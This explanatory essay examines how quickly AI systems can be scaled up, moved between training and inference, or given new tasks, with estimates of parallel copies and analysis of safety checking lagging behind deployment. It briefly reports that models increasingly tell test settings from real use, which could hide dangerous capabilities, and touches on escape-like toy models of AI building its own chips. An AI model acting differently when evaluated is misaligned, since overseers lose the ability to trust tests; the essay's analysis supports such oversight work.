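# How quickly AI systems can be scaled up or moved to new tasks, and what that means for safety

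## What does it mean to scale up, reallocate or redeploy an AI system?

An AI system is software built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted, example by example, until the model's outputs are useful. Scaling up a system means increasing the total computing power or the number of running copies available. Reallocation means moving computing power that an organisation already has from one use to another, and redeployment means giving an existing model a new task or setting. Organisations make similar changes with people by hiring, transferring and retraining them, which usually takes months. Some of the equivalent changes to AI systems take far less time. Checking that the changed system is still safe is separate work that may not keep up, and much of the safety concern comes from that gap.

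### Training a model and running it

Training is the computation that produces or changes a model. Pre-training is the stage that uses the most computation. Developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the model, and an algorithm corrects the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model for particular uses in post-training, which takes less computation and more human labour.

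All this uses compute, the usual word for chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have a great deal of compute.

Inference means running the finished model to do work. The model reads and writes text as tokens, units a little shorter than an average English word. Each token takes some computation, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of how much work the model does and how much it costs to run. One running copy of the model is called an instance. By itself, an instance answers a request and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The agent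 takes a step, receives the result and chooses the next step, and it can continue for a long time without a human directing each one.

Running a model does not normally change its weights, so anyone who has the weights file, the supporting software and enough suitable chips can start another instance without repeating the training. The research institute Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property. It says developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, while each instance needs only a few dozen. The chips that trained a model could therefore run hundreds of copies of it afterwards, perhaps more.

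Epoch AI also models how total output depends on the compute spent on training, *T*, and the compute spent on inference, *I*. It assumes that doubling *I* doubles output, because twice as many copies can run. It also assumes that training compute can substitute for inference compute, so if *T* grows by a factor of *x*, the same work needs *x*ᶜ times less *I*. In earlier research, Epoch AI estimated that the exponent *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Together, the two assumptions make output proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ. If *c* is 1, doubling both *T* and *I* quadruples output, because there are more copies and each copy is better.

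Epoch AI acknowledges that the formula has limits, such as that training and inference compute can replace each other only across a few factors of ten. The formula also assumes that copies simply add up, which is open to doubt. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that parallel instances may coordinate badly and that useful work often depends on local information, special tools and permissions. They conclude that the number of copies is a poor measure of what a deployment can accomplish.

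### Four ways to put more AI on a job

Suppose a company has a model that writes code, and now wants it to search software for flaws that an attacker could use to break in. This goal is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Suppose also that the company has 6,400 chips and that each instance of the model needs 32. Half the chips run 100 instances that write code for customers, and the other half are training the company's next model.

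The company can add compute. If it rents another 3,200 chips, it can run 100 more instances and assign them all to finding flaws, without affecting its customers or its training run. To do this, it needs a supplier with chips available and the money to rent them.

The company can also move compute from another use. Taking 1,600 chips from the training run gives it 50 more instances without new hardware, but the next model will arrive later.

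Giving the model a new task needs no extra chips. The company could tell some of its 100 code-writing instances to look for flaws instead. Some tasks need only instructions and a few examples, which leave the model's weights unchanged. Others need fine-tuning, which is further training on material from the new field, or substantial engineering. An agent that looks for flaws will probably also need tools, such as a place to run the code and check whether a suspected flaw is real.

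Those tools matter for safety as much as for performance. An agent that can confirm a flaw by exploiting it has most of what it needs to exploit flaws elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that assessments should usually cover the complete deployment: the model and its controlling software, memory, tools, credentials and surroundings. If the company gives the agent read-only access to a code repository, the agent cannot alter the code directly, but its reports may still go to people or programs with wider permissions.

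Finally, the company can use more compute on each task, for example by letting every instance produce ten times as many tokens for each file it examines. The 100 instances would get through a tenth as many files at the same output speed, but they might catch flaws that a quick pass misses. The model can use the extra tokens to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought"), make many attempts from which a checking program selects the best, or search through different approaches. Epoch AI lists all of these as ways to match the performance of a more heavily trained model by using more compute at the time of use.

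This last option has become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of the capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger training runs. The same weights can therefore show different levels of ability. The flaw-finder's ability depends partly on how many tokens the company will pay for, though extra tokens help unevenly, and some long chains of thought turn out to be irrelevant or repetitive.

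In practice a company would combine these moves, but distinguishing them is useful because they face different obstacles and need different checks.

### Three durations

Each move takes three kinds of time. Technical time is how long the engineering takes. Organisational time is how long people need to decide on the change and adapt their work to it. Checking time is how long it takes to establish that the result is safe, mainly through evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions.

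| Move | Technical time | Organisational time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding compute | Obtain and connect chips, load the model | Approve the spending, agree a contract | See whether monitoring and human review keep up with more instances |
| Moving compute | Halt the old job, save its progress, load the model | Settle which team or customer gives way | As for adding compute, and find out whether the old use included safety work |
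| Giving a new task | Write instructions, connect tools, perhaps fine-tune | Set permissions, decide who answers for the results | Test the whole deployment in its new setting |
| Spending more per task | Raise the limit on tokens or attempts | Accept higher costs or slower answers | Repeat the capability tests at the new limit |

Suppose the engineers in the example need three days to set up the flaw-finder and the managers take another week to approve it. A careful evaluation, started on the first day, takes six weeks. The agents could start work on day 10 and run for 32 days before the company learns, on day 42, whether they stay within the code they are supposed to inspect.

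Now suppose the managers take three months, as they might when opening a new department. The evaluation finishes with weeks to spare, and nobody has to choose between speed and safety. Slow procurement and committees can give testers time that no one planned for. But if the technical and organisational steps together take less time than the checks, someone has to decide to wait and accept what is lost by waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management.

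A gap between the durations is not dangerous in itself, because the company could leave the agents switched off for the 32 days or start them on a sealed copy of its own code. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about what they call the capability–control gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and what institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. They write it as *G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*), where *t* is time. They note that a widening gap may still leave existing safeguards with enough margin, and they concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale. The three durations are easier to compare because they are all measured in days.

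Checking time is nevertheless the hardest of them to determine, because some checking has to continue after the agents start work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. It has also become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which could allow a dangerous capability to go undetected. Six weeks of evaluation may therefore give the company less assurance than it expects.

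### Surge capacity

Emergency medicine has dealt with a related problem for decades, using the term surge capacity. In *Health Care System Surge Capacity Recognition, Preparedness, and Response* (2004), the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) describes surge capacity as a measurable ability to manage a sudden influx of patients. The AI equivalent is capacity beyond normal use that an organisation can draw on at short notice.

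The medical concept of surge capacity took shape after the attacks of September 2001, according to Kearns, Cairns and Cairns (2014) in *Surge Capacity and Capability*. Before then, hospitals had mostly improvised. Military planners were already using the word "surge" for factories when Baumbusch, Fleischauer and colleagues (1978) studied American makers of metal forgings, semiconductors and optical instruments in *Defense Industrial Planning for a Surge in Military Demand*. They estimated that existing defence suppliers could double their military output within a year, but that success would depend largely on the supply of labour and capital, especially skilled labour.

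Medical planners divide surge capacity into four components, the "four S's": staff (trained people), supplies (including equipment, drugs and dressings), space (buildings) and systems (the policies and procedures that coordinate the other three). *Applying the Surge Capacity Components for Capacity-Building Purposes* (Echeverri, Salio and colleagues, 2024) traces this version of the list to a 2006 paper by Barbisch and Koenig. Surge capacity as a whole has no agreed definition, but the four components have general support.

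The four S's are useful mainly because they stop people from counting only one thing. Hospitals have often measured surge capacity by counting empty beds. Adams criticises this in *Exploring the Concept of Surge Capacity* because a bed is no help without a nurse and oxygen tubing. She imagines a train derailment that releases toxic gas and sends 150 extra people to a full hospital. At least 100 of them may need admission with cardiac monitoring, and every monitored bed is taken. The hospital might cope with most disasters and still fail in this one. Counting chips can mislead in the same way, because the flaw-finding company also needs tools, permissions and people who can confirm and fix the flaws its agents report. Adams notes that systems get the least attention of the four S's and are sometimes left off the list. In an AI deployment, systems include monitoring and the authority to stop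 the agents.

Other parts of the comparison are sound. ACEP tells hospitals to create capacity by adding resources and by postponing elective procedures, which corresponds closely to adding compute and moving it from other work. ACEP also asks them to plan for "crisis capacity", when usual care is impossible and staff must adapt the level of care to the resources they have. An AI developer could likewise decide before an emergency which checks to shorten and which to keep.

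The comparison doesn't hold for staff, because people are slow to train and hard to find in a crisis. Kearns and colleagues describe hospitals calling in dermatologists and pathologists to treat the acutely injured, and giving nurses hurried "just-in-time" training. A new instance of a model needs no training of its own and is as capable as the previous one as soon as it has hardware and access. The constraint that worried both the factory planners and the hospitals therefore largely disappears for any work the model can already do, but it remains for the human reviewers, whom the company cannot copy.

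A drawback of copying a model rather than hiring people is that every instance shares the model's weaknesses. Ten hastily trained nurses will make different mistakes, and one may notice another's. The outputs of a hundred instances also vary, but if the model tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw in code, all of them will tend to overlook it, and the company may take their agreement as proof that the code is clean. When the same fault appears in many instances at once, it is called a correlated failure. It can also affect the agents' actions, for example if they all misread the same limit on where they may search.

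A hospital surge also begins with an event outside the hospital's control, whereas an AI developer can start a surge whenever it likes, whether to defend against an urgent threat or to respond to a competitor's product release. A developer that can move AI quickly could send untested agents into other people's software, but it could also send well-tested ones to find flaws before criminals do, or quickly replace a faulty model. The question is under what conditions this ability raises or lowers risk.

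## How many copies of a model can be run at once, and how much work can they do?

The tens of thousands of chips used to train a frontier model can hold hundreds of copies of it, yet forecasters often speak of millions. Most of the difference comes from what they count as a copy. One set of weights, loaded onto a few dozen chips, can process hundreds of unrelated requests at once by adding a token to every reply at each step. Each request looks like a separate assistant to its user, and forecasters usually count each one as a copy. The easiest approach is to estimate how many tokens the chips can produce in a day, then convert that output into a number of assistants or human workers.

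### From training compute to tokens

Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model with *N* weights takes about 2*N* operations per token. In training, the computer also works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about 4*N* more operations. Training therefore takes about 6*N* operations per token, or 6*ND* for a run on *D* tokens. These figures are for a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those *N* is the number of active weights.

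Dividing 6*ND* by 2*N* gives 3*D*, so the compute used to train a model could process about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes proportionally more compute per token both to train and to run.

Training a model with 200 billion active weights (*N* = 2 × 10¹¹) on 30 trillion tokens (*D* = 3 × 10¹³) takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chips that trained it in 100 days then ran it just as efficiently for another 100 days, they would process 9 × 10¹³ tokens, which is 900 billion a day or about 10 million a second. At 35 tokens a second per task, roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable, they could run about 300,000 tasks at once, day and night.

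Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimate in two ways how many tokens equal a day of human work. The first is based on people thinking at about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that compares AI systems with people on work of known length. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million.

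The result also depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful arithmetic. If training reached 40% but inference reaches only 10%, the chips produce a quarter as many tokens as they would at 40%, and the number of workers falls in proportion.

| Tokens counted as one human day | Workers at equal utilisation | Workers at a quarter of the utilisation |
|---|---|---|
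| 240,000 | 3.75 million | 940,000 |
| 800,000 | 1.1 million | 280,000 |
| 8 million | 110,000 | 28,000 |

The same chips and the same model thus yield anything from 28,000 workers to nearly 4 million.

### The memory bottleneck

Utilisation tends to be low in inference because a model writes its reply one token at a time. In training, and when the model reads a prompt, the chips can process many tokens together. When it writes, they have to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token, so memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and the processing units, often limits how fast the model can write.

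Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) contains a worked example. It concerns a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. Moving the weights takes about 869 milliseconds in total, however many users share the rack, and each user's stored context adds another 0.5. If the arithmetic and the data movement overlap perfectly, the time to serve *B* users is whichever is longer:

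time = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

With one user, the processing units would sit idle for more than 99% of the time. The two times are equal at about 870 users, and beyond that, extra users only slow one another down. This is why developers serve many requests from one set of weights, and why a model with few users is expensive to run.

Actual systems are slower than the formula predicts. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that chips reached about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their theoretical bandwidth. Adjusting for this lowered its estimate for the rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000.

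Long prompts reduce output much further. Epoch AI applied its method to the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, and estimated that together they could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. This especially affects agents, because they build up long records of the files they have read and the steps they have taken.

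The figure of 3*D* overstates how much work the copies can do, for two reasons. It leaves out attention, the operations that relate each token to the earlier ones, which require a lot of computation in long texts. It also counts a token read the same as a token written. If the model in the example reads eight tokens for each one it writes, only 100 billion of its 900 billion tokens a day are output. At 240,000 tokens per human day, that is about 420,000 workers instead of 3.75 million. Software can recover some of the lost output by storing the results of earlier reading and reusing them.

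### An estimate for OpenAI

Denain and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to OpenAI in October 2025. They estimated from press reports that the company had compute equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of it, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run models. They assumed 5% to 30% utilisation, which gave about 10²⁵ operations a day. They guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active weights, so it would need 100 to 600 billion operations per token. On those assumptions, OpenAI could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

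A second estimate used usage figures. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter as many for customers who connect their own software to the model brings the total to about 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates produced a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. For comparison, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

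At 240,000 tokens per human day, 19 trillion tokens would equal about 80 million workers. The rate from METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI gave weight to both rates and estimated a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the interval is wide enough to support very different conclusions. Better information about chips would narrow it only a little, because Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's total compute, 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, spans less than a factor of two, while the exchange rates between tokens and human work span a factor of more than 30.

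OpenAI could assign the 7 million "workers" to other tasks only by taking capacity away from ChatGPT users and other customers, who were already receiving most of the tokens.

Other researchers have divided a company's compute by the computing power of a human brain. If OpenAI can run 10²⁵ operations a day and a brain performs 10¹⁵ a second, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger. A short summary of the essay gives the number of workers as "tens of millions", so the factor of 500 may be left over from an earlier version. The brain calculation also assumes that workers never stop. Assuming eight-hour days instead would triple the count to about 350,000 and bring the two methods within a factor of 20, well within the uncertainty of either.

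Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with about half, or roughly 870,000, used for inference and the rest for research and development. Updating the earlier estimate with this figure alone raises the median from 7 million workers to nearly 13 million. This update is rough because the models and the length of the tasks people give them have also changed, among other things.

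In an October 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimated that the memory on AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. The top of the first range exceeds the number of workers in the United States. Li used memory instead of arithmetic capacity as the starting point. Tracking only arithmetic would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents, which rose 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

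### Earlier counts

Estimates this large predate the systems they now describe. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the compute used to create it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. No such system existed at the time, so his estimate relied on a forecast of the compute needed to train and run one.

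Tom Davidson, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, estimated how many tasks GPT-4 could do at once on the chips used to train it. He took its training compute as 3 × 10²⁵ operations over four months, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. He inferred from the usual relation between a model's size and its training data that each token would take about 10¹² operations. The chips could therefore process 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each. He noted that the chips would not have enough memory for 300,000 separate sets of weights, but that each set could serve many tasks.

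Davidson expected the number of parallel tasks to grow about tenfold with each new generation, as developers trained models with ten times the weights on ten times the data. The growth is tenfold because the formula 3*D* depends only on the amount of training data. Developers did not follow this pattern. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 needed fewer operations per token than Davidson had assumed for GPT-4. Part of the later growth in capacity therefore came from models that needed less compute to run.

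In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the resources used to train a powerful future model could run millions of instances of it. He expected each to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and based the number of instances on the clusters that developers were planning for about 2027. Together they would do as much as tens or hundreds of millions of people, if the model could do those people's work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use only 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. This projection depends on specialised inference chips and large efficiency gains.

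The counts differ partly because they are based on different models, and partly because some are of fast copies while others are of workers at human speed. For example, Davidson's 3 million tokens a second would make 300,000 copies by his own measure, but about 1.1 million workers if each produced 240,000 tokens a day.

Most of these sources also assumed that a developer would switch its training chips to running the finished model. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* challenges this assumption for a company that wants its AI to improve AI. Chips running millions of copies are not available for experiments or training the next model.

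### From copies to finished work

Running more copies of a model does not help with a task that none of them can do. In 2025, Epoch AI said that its estimate covered only tasks within the models' abilities, and that people could do many things that models at the time could not do with any amount of inference compute. Models have improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it had set for an employee.

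The number of tokens a model needs to match a person's work also varies with the task. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would take up, but it used more on METR's software tasks. Where a model can do the work, it is often very cheap. At 2025 prices, an hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 from a software engineer, while GPT-5 did the same work for $1 to $10. A company could therefore run several attempts at a task and still save money, if it could tell which attempt was right.

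A single agent may be no faster than a person, even when its work is cheap. At 35 tokens a second, the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 used on an hour-long task would take between 48 minutes and almost eight hours to generate. The very large totals come from working on many tasks at the same time.

Some jobs divide easily. The company in the earlier example could give each of its flaw-finding agents a different file and get through the code almost as fast as it could add agents. Redesigning the login system that all those files depend on is another matter, because each decision affects the next. Computer scientists describe the limit with Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, then *n* workers can speed it up by a factor of at most

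1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If 5% of a project has to happen in sequence, a million agents could finish it at most 20 times faster than one agent. They would probably do worse in practice, because this limit, known as Amdahl's law, doesn't account for the effort of dividing up the work and combining the results. Philip Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that this effort could hold back AI research even with millions of automated researchers.

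Supervision and the supply of suitable tasks may set a much lower limit for now. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes how the company's own staff use Codex, its coding agent. By June 2026, users at the 99th percentile were regularly generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That is equivalent to two or three agents running around the clock, even though these users have unusually good access to compute and strong reasons to use it.

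Running more copies of a model increases the volume of work more than its accuracy, because the copies share the model's weaknesses. Suppose each flaw-finding agent misses one flaw in five. If their misses were independent, four agents checking the same code would all miss only about one flaw in 600. But if half the misses are of a kind the model never recognises, one flaw in ten will get past any number of agents, and paying for four hundred would give the company little more protection than paying for four.

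### Better models as well as more copies

So far, twice the compute has meant at most twice the output. Epoch AI argues that doubling compute can more than double AI's output, because developers can use the extra chips to build a better model as well as to run more copies. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Research has a similar effect in human economies, since a good idea can raise the productivity of everyone who uses it, but an employer can't duplicate its best engineer.

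In the formula introduced earlier, output is proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ, where *I* is inference compute, *T* is training compute and *c* measures how well training can stand in for inference. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2¹⁺ᶜ, which is fourfold if *c* is 1 and about 2.8-fold if *c* is 0.5.

Developers already use extra training compute to make models that need less compute to run. In overtraining, they train a fairly small model on more data than would minimize the training compute for a given level of ability. This raises *D*, and therefore the number of tokens that the training compute could later process, 3*D*. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

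The exchange between training and inference works only over a limited range, but Epoch AI shows that increasing returns are possible despite this limit. A developer that expands both together keeps the ratio between them roughly constant, so the exchange has to hold only near that ratio. The gains must still end eventually, because at some point more training will stop improving performance on a given task, and each token will always require at least about one operation.

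Epoch AI also considers what would happen if AI systems could make their own chips. In its model, *K* is the stock of chips and *q* the share used for training, so that

d*K*/d*t* ∝ (1 − *q*) × *K* × *T*ᶜ and d*T*/d*t* = *qK*

A larger stock of chips allows more training, which makes the copies better at producing chips. Each doubling of *T* multiplies the growth rate of *K* by 2ᶜ, so growth keeps accelerating. Epoch AI calls this a toy model. In it, chips never wear out, all output goes into making more chips, and chips are the only capital, with no power stations or factories. The broader argument also leaves out falling prices, which would reduce the value of each extra unit of output.

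The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much work is more doubtful than the others. If some of the work cannot be divided, doubling the copies might multiply output by only 2ᵃ, with *a* below 1. Doubling both kinds of compute would then multiply output by 2 to the power *a*(1 + *c*). If *c* is 1, returns increase only when *a* is above one half, so doubling the copies must raise output by more than about 41%. Searching separate files for flaws would easily meet that threshold, but redesigning a shared system might not. Trammell thinks existing models of runaway AI progress lack a parameter for how well work can be divided in this way.

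## How fast can computing power be moved between training, research and customers?

The largest estimates of how many copies of a model a developer could run assume that it switches its training chips to inference. At least one developer has made this switch daily with some of its chips. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic was running its Claude models on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, most of them for inference. The company used some of the chips for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customer demand rose.

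This routine makes sense only if switching is fairly quick. Two switches a day would leave the chips idle for 1.4% of the time if each took ten minutes, and 17% if each took two hours.

### From a training job to a running model

The company that wants its code-writing model to look for security flaws has 3,200 chips training its next model. Suppose it moves 1,600 of them to the current model, enough to run 50 more instances. Suppose also that both models have a trillion weights, like Kimi K2.6, and that the company's storage can read or write 100 gigabytes a second. These round numbers are meant to show which steps take longest.

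First the engineers have to stop the training job without losing its progress. They save a checkpoint, which is a copy of everything the job needs to resume: the weights, several other numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, and the job's place in the training data. At 14 bytes per weight, the checkpoint is 14 terabytes and takes 140 seconds to write. If the job stops without warning, the company has to restart it from the last checkpoint. With one checkpoint an hour, it would lose half an hour of work on average, or 1,600 chip-hours across the 3,200 chips.

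The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, then ends the old programs and clears the chips' memory, which should take seconds. Training can restart on the remaining 1,600 chips once engineers have redivided the work among them. It will run at about half its former speed, so each week that the company keeps the other chips off training delays its next model by about half a week.

The next step is to load the model. Running it requires the weights but none of the training algorithm's other numbers, and developers often store the weights less precisely for inference. At one byte per weight, each instance needs one terabyte. Reading 50 copies from storage would take 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. But the 100 instances already serving customers each hold a copy of the same weights. If 50 of them each send a copy directly to a new instance at 100 gigabytes a second, loading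 takes 10 seconds. This requires a fast network between the two groups of chips, and the copying may temporarily slow replies to customers.

Before a loaded instance can answer requests, the serving software has to reserve memory for users' text, prepare its programs for the particular chips and run some test requests, which might take a few minutes. The load balancer, which shares out requests among instances, can then start sending it work. This last step is almost immediate. In a large inference service at Microsoft, the median time from a request to the first token of the reply was about 0.1 seconds (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*).

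If nothing goes wrong, the whole move might take ten minutes. Returning the chips to training can take longer, because some customers will be in the middle of a task. The load balancer can stop sending new requests to an instance and let it finish its current ones, which takes seconds or minutes for ordinary replies. An agent may work for hours, but it can usually change instances between steps, since the new instance can reread the agent's record of the task. This rereading uses compute when the company has less of it for customers.

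### What happens in production

Ten minutes is a best case. Ranganathan and colleagues examined all 156 high-severity incidents on the Microsoft service from April to June 2025 and recorded the first action that resolved each one.

| Action | Incidents | Share | How engineers applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored the problem until it passed | 75 | 48% | Manually |
| Made an urgent change to code or settings | 44 | 28% | Manually |
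| Added capacity | 15 | 10% | Manually |
| Restarted machines and rebalanced the load | 14 | 9% | Partly automatically |
| Rerouted traffic | 7 | 4% | Partly automatically |
| Deleted a deployment | 1 | 1% | Manually |

Engineers did more than monitor in 81 incidents, and in 36 of those (44%) they moved or added compute. Ranganathan and colleagues describe rerouting and rebalancing as quick ways to recover, and adding capacity as effective but expensive. They say rebalancing is limited by the number of spare GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia makes). Software can take a faulty machine out of service in seconds, but this helps customers only if a healthy machine has room for the work.

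Rerouting probably works more often than its low share suggests. When software diverts traffic quickly enough, customers may notice nothing, and the event may never become a high-severity incident.

Recovery as a whole was slow. A quarter of the incidents in April took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, rising to about 49 hours in May. These times include noticing the problem, finding its cause and fixing it. Urgent code changes were the slowest fixes because engineers had to validate them. The times are a poor guide to how long rerouting alone takes, but they give a realistic idea of how long a service can stay impaired when people have to work out what to do.

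Some of the incidents show what can go wrong when a developer starts a model on different machines. Mistakes in model configuration caused 25 incidents, about 20 of which involved missing or incorrect headers, the labels that specify how the serving software should handle a request. In 74% of all incidents, users received a general server error. Ranganathan and colleagues take this as a sign that the service kept routing requests to instances that couldn't answer them. The load balancer depends on health probes, which are automatic tests of each instance, and a probe can pass while real requests fail.

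They recommend automating more of the decisions to reroute, restart and add capacity. This would shorten many outages. But moving the work is the wrong response to some faults. In one of their cases, bursts of requests with unusual settings overwhelmed the machines running vision and reasoning models. Diverting those requests might have overloaded other machines. The engineers instead limited how much work could wait in the queue and how much each customer could send.

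### Why chips are only partly interchangeable

The ten-minute estimate also assumed that the training chips were suitable for inference. Most AI chips can do both training and inference, but how well they do each depends on their network, memory, location and software.

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in groups. Each group processes its own share of the data, and then all the groups combine their corrections to the weights before any can begin the next step. This requires very fast connections, and the faster chips have to wait for the slowest ones. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 older chips and 100,000 newer ones that are twice as fast. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the newer ones sit idle half the time, and the cluster loses a third of its potential output. Engineers can give the faster chips larger shares, but this complicates the software. Mixing chips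 is easier for inference because separate instances don't need to exchange anything, so the operator can run some entirely on old chips and others entirely on new ones.

This difference may explain an unusual deal between competitors. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to lease all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the mixture of GPU types may have been a key reason for leasing it out. Grok was originally trained there, so the mixture more likely made training inefficient than impossible, although according to the article's headline the cluster couldn't be used to train Grok.

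Anthropic wanted Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* reported that the chips would come online within a month, and that some business customers could then generate ten times as many tokens a minute as before. SpaceX says in its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it can use its compute for its own AI products while also selling some of it to others. At the time, it was training its next model, Grok 5, at a newer site. A cluster that was of limited use for one developer's training thus became useful for another developer's customers within weeks.

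Because memory bandwidth limits inference more than training, chips with high arithmetic capacity but modest memory bandwidth may perform well in training but poorly in inference.

Data centres far from users are better suited to training and long agent tasks than to live conversation. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a data centre 10,000 kilometres away adds at least a tenth of a second to each exchange. That would double the median wait for a first token on the Microsoft service. Someone talking to a voice assistant might notice the delay, but an engineer who has given an agent an hour of work would not.

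Software can be the slowest of these obstacles to remove. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium chips run different low-level programs. To move a model to a different kind of chip, engineers have to rewrite or adapt those programs, find a good way to divide the model among the new chips, and check the results. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, and a small difference may change which token the model chooses. Safety testers who evaluate a model on one kind of chip are therefore assuming that it behaves the same way on the others.

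Anthropic has done much of this work in advance. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, led the effort to use chips from Amazon, Google and AMD as well as Nvidia. Experience with one kind of chip also influences later purchases. CNA's *Anthropic to use Google's AI chips worth tens of billions* reported that when Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, one reason it gave was its experience training and serving models on them.

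Anthropic now has what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns work to chips across its cloud suppliers. The company says this took years of significant investment to build (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer without such software might own plenty of compute and still be unable to move a model onto most of it in an emergency.

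### Anthropic's shared pool

In October 2026, Anthropic made public its S-1, the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but it doesn't disclose how it divides that compute among training, research and customers.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the division from the company's accounts.

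| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Adding free users brings the 2026 share to about a third. Spending on serving customers still more than doubled over the year, but only about a fifth of the increase in total spending went to paying customers, while at least 70% went to training, research and internal use. In December 2025, by contrast, Epoch AI estimated that about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference. That estimate is only roughly comparable with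 the spending shares, because it measures chips rather than dollars.

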